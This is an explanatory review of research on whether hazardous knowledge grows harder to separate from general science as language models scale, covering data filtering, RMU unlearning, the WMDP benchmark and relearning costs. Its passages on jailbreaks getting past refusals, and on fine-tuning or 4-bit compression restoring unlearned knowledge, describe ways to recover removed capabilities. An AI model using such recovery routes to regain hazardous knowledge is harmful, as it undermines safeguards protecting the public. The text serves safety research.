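# Does dangerous knowledge become harder to separate from general science as AI models grow?

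## The question and the ways to measure it

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers run it over trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjust its weights until it predicts the next token well. Pretraining doesn't filter out dangerous knowledge, so a model that learns enough biology to help a medical student will probably also learn some that could help someone build a weapon. Developers would like to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, but the two overlap. For example, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that manufacturing vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. It is an open question whether dangerous knowledge becomes harder to separate from the rest as models grow.

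Most developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* for also removing the dangerous knowledge, because refusal training leaves it in place and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the refusals) can bring it out. A model that lacks the knowledge stays safe even when the jailbreak works. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of such a model can switch off any external filter, fine-tune the model (train it further on text of their own choosing) and pass on copies that no developer can recall.

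The forget domain is the subject that developers want the model not to know, and the retain domain is the knowledge it should keep. The closest retain domain is the retained subject most similar to the forget domain, such as biology when researchers remove medicine. Collateral damage is the performance lost on the retain domain because of the removal. Entanglement is the degree to which a model cannot lose the forget domain without losing part of the retain domain, or cannot keep the retain domain without regaining the forget domain.

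### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering happens before training. A classifier scores the training text for forget-domain content, and developers exclude the documents or individual tokens that score high. With token filtering, the model still processes the rest of the document but gets no training signal from the flagged tokens, which some variants replace with a placeholder. Filtering is appealing because, as Casper and colleagues note, knowledge is hard to remove from a model after training.

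Filtering can still damage neighbouring science, because documents rarely cover only one subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from a corpus of educational web pages. By their token-level labels, only about half of the tokens in the documents their classifier flagged were medical, so a filter that removes whole documents also discards the non-medical half.

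Post-hoc unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights. The usual example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes from the text it is given. Engineers pick a layer, feed the model both forget-domain text and harmless text, and adjust the weights to reduce

‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²

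where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preservation. The left-hand term drives the activations for forget-domain text towards noise. The right-hand term holds those for harmless text where they were. Text from a neighbouring subject presumably produces activations much like those of the forget domain, so some of the noise lands on the neighbour.

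Li and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they applied a close relative of RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy held up on college biology and college computer science but fell sharply on virology and computer security, the school subjects closest to the knowledge they were removing, even though those questions were introductory. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the gain in safety would be worth the loss of general ability.

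To measure forgetting, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and instead cover its precursors, its components and closely related topics, on the theory that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the rest. A low score is therefore decent evidence that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may recall the separate facts without being able to reason from one to the next.

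A model can score low on a test after unlearning even though its weights still contain the facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took a set of unlearned facts that can't be inferred from one another, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had erased the facts, the retraining should not have helped. Instead, it recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining with every method they tried, including RMU. A benchmark score taken straight after unlearning is therefore rather weak evidence of separation, and any study of scale that relies on that score alone measures how well a method hides knowledge.

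### Four versions of the question

Casper and colleagues, who described 16 unsolved technical problems in August 2026, say it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering. A sample-efficient model learns more from each example. Every filter misses some documents, and a model that could learn a dangerous subject from a handful of them would need a stricter filter, which would also remove more harmless science. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that passes a filter.

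Part of the reason the matter is still open is that "harder to separate" can mean several things. Four of them are measurable.

- Does collateral damage per unit of forgetting rise with scale? Here one removes the forget domain from models of several sizes and divides what each lost on the retain domain by what it lost on the forget domain.
- Does relearning cost fall? This asks how much fine-tuning brings the forget domain back.
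- Does the knowledge spread over more of the network? If a subject occupies a few parts of a small model and many parts of a large one, an engineer has more to find and more to disturb.
- Does reconstruction improve? Reconstruction means inferring removed knowledge from knowledge that was kept, without training on the removed material again. The worry is that a good enough reasoner could work much of it out from first principles.

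The answers may differ. For example, developers might remove the same subject from two hypothetical models, one ten times the size of the other.

| Invented measurement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-domain accuracy, before and after removal | 55%, 30% | 80%, 30% |
| Accuracy on the closest retain domain, before and after | 60%, 55% | 85%, 77% |
| Fine-tuning tokens that restore the forget domain | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
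| Share of weights that carry the forget domain | 2% | 6% |
| Forget-domain accuracy after removal, with time to reason from retained science | 31% | 50% |

The smaller model lost 5 points on neighbouring science for 25 points of forgetting on the dangerous subject, or 0.20 per point. The larger one lost 8 for 50, or 0.16. By this measure of collateral damage, separation got easier with scale, even though the larger model lost more in absolute terms. A team that ran only this test would miss that separation got harder by every other measure: the larger model relearns the subject from half as much text, stores it in more of its weights, and recovers much of it through reasoning.

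The measures can also diverge in other ways. If a subject were spread over many weights that nothing else uses, removing it would be laborious but fairly harmless. A model that had lost every document on a subject, and was very slow to relearn it, might still reconstruct some of it. Deeb and Roger encountered a mild form of this problem when they defined removal. Their definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, because a model with some general knowledge can often narrow down the others.

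### Compute slowdown and compute ratio

Most experiments on scale use small models, which do badly on multiple-choice tests even when no knowledge has been removed. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller untreated models were too weak on such tests to give any signal. Researchers therefore use loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text from a subject.

Raw loss is hard to interpret because lowering it by 0.1 takes little compute early in training and a great deal late. A gap of 0.1 between two models could therefore be trivial or large. Converting the gap into compute avoids this problem by measuring how much compute it would take to train an ordinary, untreated model to the same loss.

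compute slowdown = (compute spent on the treated model) ÷ (compute an untreated model needs to reach the same forget-domain loss)

Suppose a filtered model took 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train and ends with a loss of 3.0 on medical text. If an untreated model reaches 3.0 after 10¹⁸ operations, the slowdown is 100. The developer paid for a hundred times more medical learning than the model got. (Rathi and Radford print the fraction the other way up in their appendix, but the figures they report, including a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest models, follow the definition above.)

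The compute ratio is the inverse, 0.01 in this example. Roland and colleagues define it from the training history of an untreated model of the same size:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) ÷ L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here ℓ(M, D) is the final loss of the treated model M on subject D, B is the untreated baseline, and L⁻¹ gives the training step at which the baseline reached a given loss. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the treated model's final loss on virology equals the baseline's loss at step 2,500, the compute ratio is 0.25 and the slowdown is 4. The compute ratio measures forgetting and collateral damage on one scale, and a perfect removal would have a ratio of 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 on everything else.

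Rathi and Radford estimate the untreated compute from a series of finished models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues estimate it from one model's progress through training. A small model that has finished training generally reaches a mediocre loss with less compute than a large model stopped early. Rathi and Radford's version should therefore give larger slowdowns for the same gap in loss, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

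Very large slowdowns also need some care. Loss tends to fall as a small power of compute. If an untreated model's loss on some subject falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), then

compute slowdown = (treated loss ÷ untreated loss)²⁰

and a loss 20% above the untreated model's gives a slowdown of 38, while one 50% above gives about 3,300. The metric is doing its job here, since those last bits of loss really are expensive. But a slowdown in the thousands does not mean that the model is thousands of times worse at the subject.

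More important for the question of scale, slowdown compares a treated model with an untreated one at the same compute. The filtered model described earlier had a slowdown of 100 at 10²⁰ operations. If a bigger filtered model, at 10²² operations, had a slowdown of 1,000, filtering would have become ten times more effective. Yet the smaller filtered model would match an untreated model of 10¹⁸ operations and the bigger one would match an untreated model of 10¹⁹, so the bigger one would still be better at the forbidden subject. Slowdown is therefore the right measure of whether filtering keeps pace with scale, but absolute loss is the better measure of whether models will pass a fixed level of danger, and it could lead to a gloomier conclusion from the same experiment.

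### What relearning costs, and as a share of what

Relearning cost is the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring a treated model back to the forget-domain performance of an untreated model of the same size. Larger untreated models have lower loss, so a larger treated model must reach a lower loss.

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no natural baseline, so a model's recovery in 500 steps doesn't by itself show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. I think the best available answer is to compare the model with a filtered model, which saw little of the material in the first place. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this comparison. It reports the number of fine-tuning tokens each treated model needs, and also divides that number by the number a filtered model of the same size needs.

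The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss for a given compute budget, uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models also see more data. If a model has N parameters and relearning takes R tokens, the compute for relearning is proportional to N × R, and relearning's share of pretraining is R ÷ 20N. This share is the same in tokens as in compute, because converting to compute multiplies both relearning and pretraining tokens by N. If R stays constant while the model grows tenfold, relearning takes the same number of tokens and ten times the compute, but its share of pretraining falls to a tenth.

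Glarou and Jaggi's results show how much this matters. They used two methods to remove medical knowledge from models with 113 million to 1,030 million parameters. One only filtered documents, and the other also trained the model against medical text during pretraining. The table below lists their token counts, and its other figures are calculated from those counts and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

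| Relearning cost | 113M parameters | 1,030M parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, in tokens | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | down by about a quarter |
| Filtering, in compute | | | up about 7-fold |
| Filtering, as a share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | down about 12-fold |
| Filtering plus suppression, in tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | up about 5-fold |
| Filtering plus suppression, in compute | | | up about 49-fold |
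| Filtering plus suppression, as a share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | down by about 40% |

So even the method whose resistance grows fastest looks weaker with scale if its resistance is reported as a share. The right unit depends on who is asking. An attacker has to find the text and pay for the computing, so tokens and compute measure the obstacle they face. The share measures how small the attack is compared with training the model from scratch. Under compute-optimal training, the share tends to fall as models grow, because the number of pretraining tokens grows in proportion to model size. A developer who trains on more than 20 tokens per parameter increases that number further, so if R stays the same, the share shrinks again even though the attacker's job has not changed.

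Roland and colleagues instead give every model the same half a million or so tokens of fine-tuning per forget domain and measure how much of the subject returns. This avoids a target that changes with model size, but the same number of tokens is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, half a million tokens is 0.05% of the training data for a model with 50 million parameters and 0.0005% for one with 5 billion. They say they expect some decline in recovery for this reason, so a favourable trend on this test is weaker evidence than it looks.

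### Stand-in subjects, and scale versus capability

Glarou and Jaggi's study used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one, so none of its models lost hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford also use medicine, and explain that they could not afford to train models big enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Medicine is a useful proxy because small models can learn some of it, good tests exist, and a related subject, biology, can serve as the closest retain domain.

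Medicine is also a much larger field than the hazardous part of virology. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole domains of science or engineering, but not when it removes more niche topics. If they are right, experiments on medicine may make filtering look more effective than it would be for hazardous virology.

Scale and capability are different variables. Scale is a model's number of parameters and the compute used to train it, while capability is what the model can do. Within one of these experiments they rise together because every model in the series follows the same recipe. Elsewhere they often diverge, because better data, more training after pretraining, a search tool or more time to reason can each make a model more capable without adding parameters. Spread through the network plausibly depends on scale,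 but reconstruction seems to depend much more on capability. A series of small models that differ only in size may therefore provide no evidence about reconstruction.

Rathi and Radford raise this possibility about their own result. They found that filtering gets more effective with scale, but they warn that the trend could be U-shaped. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples retrieved by a search tool. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, so they could not have observed a reversal that occurs only in larger models.

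## Why larger models might mix knowledge more, or less

There is a plausible argument that knowledge gets harder to separate as models grow, and a plausible argument that it gets easier.

Larger models might mix knowledge more because they use the same structure across subjects. A small model might learn a drug's effect and a hormone's effect as unrelated patterns, while a larger one might learn a single mechanism that covers both. Developers then couldn't delete that mechanism for medicine and keep it for biology, because the model has only one copy. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so they would learn more from the text that a filter misses.

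The argument that larger models mix knowledge less is based on width, the fixed number of dimensions in a layer's activations. A language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions, so many of its representations overlap, and changing one disturbs others. Larger models are usually wider, so they need less overlap and can keep subjects apart.

| Measure | If mixing grows with scale | If mixing declines with scale |
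|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage per unit of forgetting | Rises, most of all on the closest retain domain | Falls |
| Relearning cost, in tokens | Falls, because retained science gives a head start | Holds steady or rises |
| Compute slowdown from filtering | Falls, because retained text and missed documents teach more | Rises, because retained text teaches less about the forget domain |
| Spread through the network | The forget domain shares more weights with other subjects | It shares fewer |
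| Reconstruction | Improves | Gets no help from shared structure |

### Do larger models share more between subjects?

No one seems to have directly measured whether larger models mix sciences such as biology and medicine more than smaller ones do. The nearest evidence comes from languages, which express the same content in different forms, and it conflicts. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) compared BLOOM models of several sizes and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, the pattern of active neurons depended less on a text's language and more on its meaning, as the growth argument predicts. But *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) reports that larger models tend to process each language in a separate region of activation space, while smaller ones mostly use a shared space. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*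 (2026) examined the parts of a network that make verbs agree with their subjects. In some model families, these parts became more alike across languages as size increased, while in others the similarity levelled off or barely changed.

Larger models can also separate concepts that smaller models represent together. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, suggest that a small model may use one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and so on. If general features of biology split in the same way, a larger model would be easier to edit.

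If larger models use more of the same mechanisms for dangerous knowledge and general science, removing a shared mechanism would hurt both, but the shared part may not be the dangerous part. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2024) treats a fact as a triple such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). A model cannot derive the name of a capital from general geography, so it has to store the name separately. An engineer could in principle delete that fact without affecting general geography, and the model could not rebuild it from what remained. The argument that growth makes knowledge harder to separate is therefore strongest for knowledge that follows from general principles and weak for arbitrary details, although a capable model may infer some of those details from scattered evidence.

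### Do larger models learn more from traces?

The evidence for this premise is better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts much more effectively than models with 1 billion. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation. They trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare, and proved that in this setting the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest

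utility = (how often the task appears) × (how much the feature matters to the task)

Suppose a task makes up half the data and one of its minor features has an importance of 0.01. The utility of that feature is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If another task makes up 0.1% of the data and its main feature has an importance of 1, the utility of that feature is only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A narrow network with one dimension left would use it for the minor feature of the common task, while a wider network would have room for both features.

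Huang and colleagues then withheld a rare task for long stretches, 1,280 training steps in one case, and brought it back in bursts. Narrow networks learned the task after each burst and lost it again as the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept what they had learned and added to it, because they soon learned the common tasks well enough that those tasks barely changed their weights. Similarly, among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

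Text on the dangerous subject that a filter misses is also rare, so a larger model may retain it where a smaller model would keep forgetting it. This happens because of reduced interference, which is also the basis of the argument that larger models mix knowledge less. More width could therefore make a subject easier to remove from a finished model but harder to keep out with a filter, so the effect of scale on separation would depend on the method of removal.

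Large models can also learn from very poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both raw and after standard quality filtering. Most of the filtered versions kept their advantage at 15 million parameters however long training went on, but at 330 million or more, the raw text gave better results after enough training.

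Mohri and colleagues also added junk text to the data. Random strings of letters did less harm as models grew. Documents with their words shuffled eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model at every amount tested except the largest, which was eight times the original data. They point out that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

This raises some concern about token filtering, since a document without its most dangerous words may still show which of the remaining words belong together. But Mohri and colleagues studied filters that select text by quality rather than subject, and unfiltered text often gave better results only after the model had trained on it many times. Few hazardous documents should slip past a filter, and a developer need not repeat them in training.

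### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study the inside of networks usually describe a feature, meaning a recognisable property of the input, as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present at the same time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare enough, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature makes others look slightly active too. Rare features seldom occur together, so the benefit of storing more of them usually outweighs the interference.

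A toy calculation shows how width affects interference. Represent two unrelated features as randomly chosen arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, and measure their overlap by the dot product, which is 0 for arrows at right angles and 1 for identical arrows. Rotate the space until the first arrow lies along the first axis. The overlap is now simply the first coordinate of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. Therefore

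average squared overlap = 1/m, and typical overlap ≈ 1/√m

Now suppose two related features, such as one from medicine and one from biology, share a component that gives them an overlap of 0.3 regardless of the network's size.

| Width | Typical overlap of unrelated features | Typical range for related features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

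Extra width reduces the accidental overlap between unrelated subjects, but not the overlap between subjects that are actually related. The interference argument is therefore a reason to expect that removing virology from a wider model will do less damage to its knowledge of French poetry, but no reason to expect less damage to the rest of biology, which matters most for entanglement.

Real models follow the 1/m rule fairly well. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Each of these vectors stands for one token, though, and a subject such as medicine involves thousands of tokens that other subjects also use.

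The gain from size is also modest. Liu and colleagues infer that parameters grow roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a model with 100 times the parameters is only about 6 times as wide, and its typical overlap is about 2.5 times smaller. They say that beyond 70 billion parameters, developers seem to add mostly depth, which would not reduce this kind of overlap. A larger model may also have more features active at once. If k random features are active in a model of width m, their squared interference adds up to about k/m, so extra width doesn't reduce the total if k grows as fast as m. Elhage and colleagues left open whether, with enough scale, superposition would disappear, affect a constant fraction of features or even increase.

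It is also uncertain whether less overlap means less damage when someone changes the weights. *RL's Razor* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models forgot less during fine-tuning, but its own experiment did not reproduce the pattern. When Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on science questions, the trade-off between gaining the new skill and losing old ones was the same at every size. This is only weak evidence against the argument that larger models mix knowledge less. By Liu and colleagues' rule, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters cuts the typical overlap by only about a quarter, so a benefit would be easy to miss. The experiment also involved adding a skill, which differs from removing a subject.

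### Room for more facts

Mixing might also decline with size because larger models have more storage capacity, so they could store each subject separately instead of squeezing several into the same weights. Allen-Zhu estimates that a model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than his estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that capacity grows linearly with size, and a line fitted to models with at most 38 million parameters predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger.

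A storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter works out to 0.1 bits per training token at the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of model size. A larger model therefore gains spare capacity only to the extent that its additional training text repeats earlier material. Even with spare capacity, a model might not store dangerous knowledge and general science separately, because a shared feature may still be the best way to predict text about both.

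Mohri and colleagues' theoretical model has the same gap. They prove that a simple linear network learning k tasks can fit them all without interference once its rank (the number of independent patterns it can hold) reaches k. The proof assumes that the tasks have completely separate inputs. That is reasonable for English and random strings, but medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi conjecture that larger models differentiate medicine from other subjects earlier in training, which would help to fill the gap if they are right.

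### How widely models spread what they know

No published study seems to have measured how much of a network carries a whole scientific subject, or how that changes as the network grows. The closest studies looked at single features and single facts.

Gurnee and colleagues examined more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained simple classifiers that used from 256 neurons down to just one, and measured how well each classifier detected the feature. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature detectably. This was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech hardly changed with model size, and some of the simplest features of text were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models.

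However, a model doesn't necessarily depend on a neuron just because that neuron alone can detect a feature. Gurnee and colleagues also switched off a single neuron that responded to French. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, a 40-fold difference. The largest model has about 44 times as many neurons, so this is roughly what one would expect if French took up the same share of both networks. If so, an engineer would have to find many more neurons in the larger model but would disturb the same fraction of it. A test of one neuron for one language is only weak evidence for this.

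Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured overlap between facts in a way that bears directly on removal. They took the vectors that a layer uses to look up 128 facts and rescaled them to strip out correlations common to all the facts. For facts i and j, with rescaled vectors kᵢ and kⱼ, they computed

p(i, j) = (kᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ (kᵢ · kᵢ)

The value p measures how much a standard edit to fact i also changes fact j, with 0 meaning that fact j doesn't change and 1 meaning that both change equally. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, values of p tended to cluster more tightly around 0 as models grew. Something besides size also mattered, since the Llama-2 models had more overlap than some much smaller models from the other families.

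Some pairs overlapped strongly at every model size, like the related features in the toy calculation. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related knowledge. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also scored 1.00, and in each pair the two names end in the same characters. The first layer has little information beyond the tokens themselves, so some of this overlap may come from spelling rather than meaning.

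## Unlearning applied to finished models of different sizes

Several teams have run the same unlearning method on finished models of different sizes. Most removed facts about real or invented people, and only one removed hazardous science.

### Damage per point of forgetting

The test on hazardous science is also the oldest. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 and applied it to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B (34 billion parameters) and Mixtral-8x7B (about 47 billion, of which it uses only about 13 billion on any one token). They tested each model before and after on the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The last row of the table below shows the points lost on MMLU divided by the average number of points removed from the two hazardous subjects.

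| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity accuracy, before and after | 63.7%, 31.2% | 75.3%, 30.7% | 74.8%, 34.0% |
| Cybersecurity accuracy, before and after | 44.0%, 28.2% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% |
| MMLU accuracy, before and after | 58.1%, 57.1% | 72.6%, 70.6% | 68.2%, 67.1% |
| MMLU points lost per hazardous point removed | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.035 |

Yi-34B lost about 50% more than Zephyr-7B for each point removed, while Mixtral lost slightly less than Zephyr. Three models that also differ in architecture and training data can't establish a trend. The choice of method mattered far more, since the loss per point removed varied up to 75-fold between methods on Zephyr but less than twofold between models. Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr, and the same calculation gives losses of about 0.6, 1.5 and 3.1 points for each point removed.

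The ratios for RMU look tiny partly because MMLU is broad. If two of its 57 subjects each fell by 30 points and the others held steady, an average that weighted all subjects equally would fall by only about 1 point. A 1-point loss can therefore hide severe damage to virology and computer security, the subjects where Li and colleagues found such damage in Zephyr-7B. Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining it takes to recover knowledge after RMU, and Glarou and Jaggi measured RMU's damage to biology. Their results are better evidence about scale because both used series of models that share a training recipe.

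Results on newer models are also mixed. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on profiles of 60 invented people, then tried to make each model forget five of them. Each profile had two dozen images and a set of personal records. Before unlearning, every Qwen3-VL model answered nearly all direct questions about personal details correctly. The table below covers the methods that removed a substantial share of those correct answers for the five people without erasing almost everything the model had learned about the other 55. It shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on the 55 for each point removed on the five.

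| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| MMUnlearner, language weights | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| MMUnlearner, vision weights | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMUnlearner, both | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Gradient difference trains the model away from the forgotten profiles and towards the retained ones. MMUnlearner changes only the weights that seem most important for what the model should forget. The largest model did worst with all four methods, but the ratio doesn't rise steadily with model size, since MMUnlearner did the least damage to the middle-sized model. MMUnlearner also removed more from the largest model (78 to 84 points, against 41 to 66 in the others), and the last points of forgetting may well do the most damage.

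The pattern did not hold in another model family, LLaVA-1.5. After unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both had 42% accuracy on the forgotten people's details and about 94% on the retained people's. However, the larger model revealed more when questioned indirectly. It still identified a related person from clues 31% of the time, compared with 13% for the smaller one.

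Architecture can matter more than a modest difference in size. Plain gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget, left LLaVA-1.5-13B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 with similar accuracy on the forgotten people, 55% and 58%. But LLaVA kept only 66% accuracy on the retained people, while Llama kept 90%. Sun and colleagues conclude that size changes the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, but not in a consistent direction. Their forget set contained only five people, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

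### What larger models still know afterwards

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) compared sizes more cleanly in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented writers. They first taught each model about all the writers and then had it forget a tenth of them.

The researchers compared two methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of the original answers. Their own method, MASC, lowers the probability of an original token only while that token is clearly more likely than the ten most likely alternatives, and stops once this is no longer true for enough of the original tokens.

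Di Gennaro and colleagues measured recall by how closely a model's answer overlapped with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a power law to the scores:

score = C × Nᵃ

where N is the number of parameters and C and a are constants. Before unlearning, a was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for paraphrased ones. A 14-fold increase in size, from 0.5 to 7 billion, therefore multiplied exact recall by 14^0.269, or about 2.0, and paraphrased recall by 14^0.111, or about 1.3. Larger models had become better at reproducing the answers, and especially at reproducing them when the question had its original wording. These two exponents describe how the models learned the biographies, so they are no evidence that larger models resist unlearning.

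After unlearning, recall hardly varied with model size. The exponents were between −0.04 and 0.02, with a lot of scatter, and overlap on the original questions was about 0.4 at every size. The larger models had recalled more before unlearning, so they must have lost more.

But 0.4 may be close to the lowest score possible on this test. Di Gennaro and colleagues report that a Llama-2-7B model trained only on the retained biographies scored about 0.40 on the ones it had never seen, presumably because it had picked up the style of the answers. The scores may therefore be similar across model sizes because every model had reached that minimum. MASC's stopping rule also makes similar scores more likely, because it ends training when a model meets a set condition, whatever its size.

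Usefulness on the retained material rose with size, by a factor of about 1.5 over the 14-fold range, and this trend fitted the power law closely. The fit describes how good the models were after unlearning, and larger models are usually better before unlearning too, so it doesn't show that they suffered less collateral damage. Testing that would require measuring how far the score fell during unlearning at each size.

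A low recall score can also be easy to reverse. In a separate test with one 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO reduced verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books from 99.7 to 0 on a 100-point scale. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, with no further training, raised recall back to 71. With MASC, recall stayed below 1 after the same compression. SimNPO's similar scores across model sizes may therefore mean that it hides the biographies about equally well at each size without removing them.

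Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found evidence that the problem of unlearning hiding knowledge instead of removing it grows with model size. They trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then used questions and answers to unlearn one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer. They tested the models both by asking the question and by having them complete the biography from its opening.

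In the smallest model, accuracy on questions fell below 20% both for people mentioned often and for people mentioned rarely. Accuracy on biography completion stayed about 20 percentage points higher for those mentioned often. Frequently mentioned facts kept an advantage at every model size. Larger models answered fewer of the questions but completed more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened as models grew.

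Krishnan and colleagues summarise this as a growing mismatch between tests based on generated answers and tests based on probabilities. But their measurements across sizes compare questions with completions. They tested probabilities directly, by having the model judge an answer true or false, only in a separate experiment on one model, OLMo-7B. That experiment used real facts, such as capital cities and who wrote which book, and again the frequent ones were harder to unlearn.

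Reduced interference could explain both why larger models are more useful and why they forget less deeply. If a wider network stores more of its knowledge separately, it may also store the habit of answering a question separately from the biography itself, so training against the answers would leave the biography intact. An evaluator who only asked questions would then see strong forgetting with little damage to other knowledge, and would wrongly conclude that separation had become easier. This explanation is speculative, and models with at most 210 million parameters are weak evidence about large ones.

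Scale could also affect unlearning indirectly, by changing how often facts appear in training. Under compute-optimal training, each fact would appear about ten times as often for a model with ten times the parameters if its text came from the same sources, which matches the difference between Krishnan and colleagues' two groups. Facts could therefore get harder to unlearn in larger models even if the number of parameters made no difference. However, hazardous details are probably much rarer in training text than general biology, which should help a developer remove those details while keeping the general biology.

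### Connected facts and the choice of method

Frequent facts also tend to have more links to other facts. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether such links predict what survives unlearning. They built one graph of characters, places and events from the Harry Potter books, and another of entities from the Wikipedia articles of United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010. An edge joins two entities that appear together in the source text. The main score for a prompt is

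score = Σ (mentions of the entity) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity)

where the sum runs over the entities that the prompt names. For example, a prompt that names Harry Potter once and a minor character two steps away once would score 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

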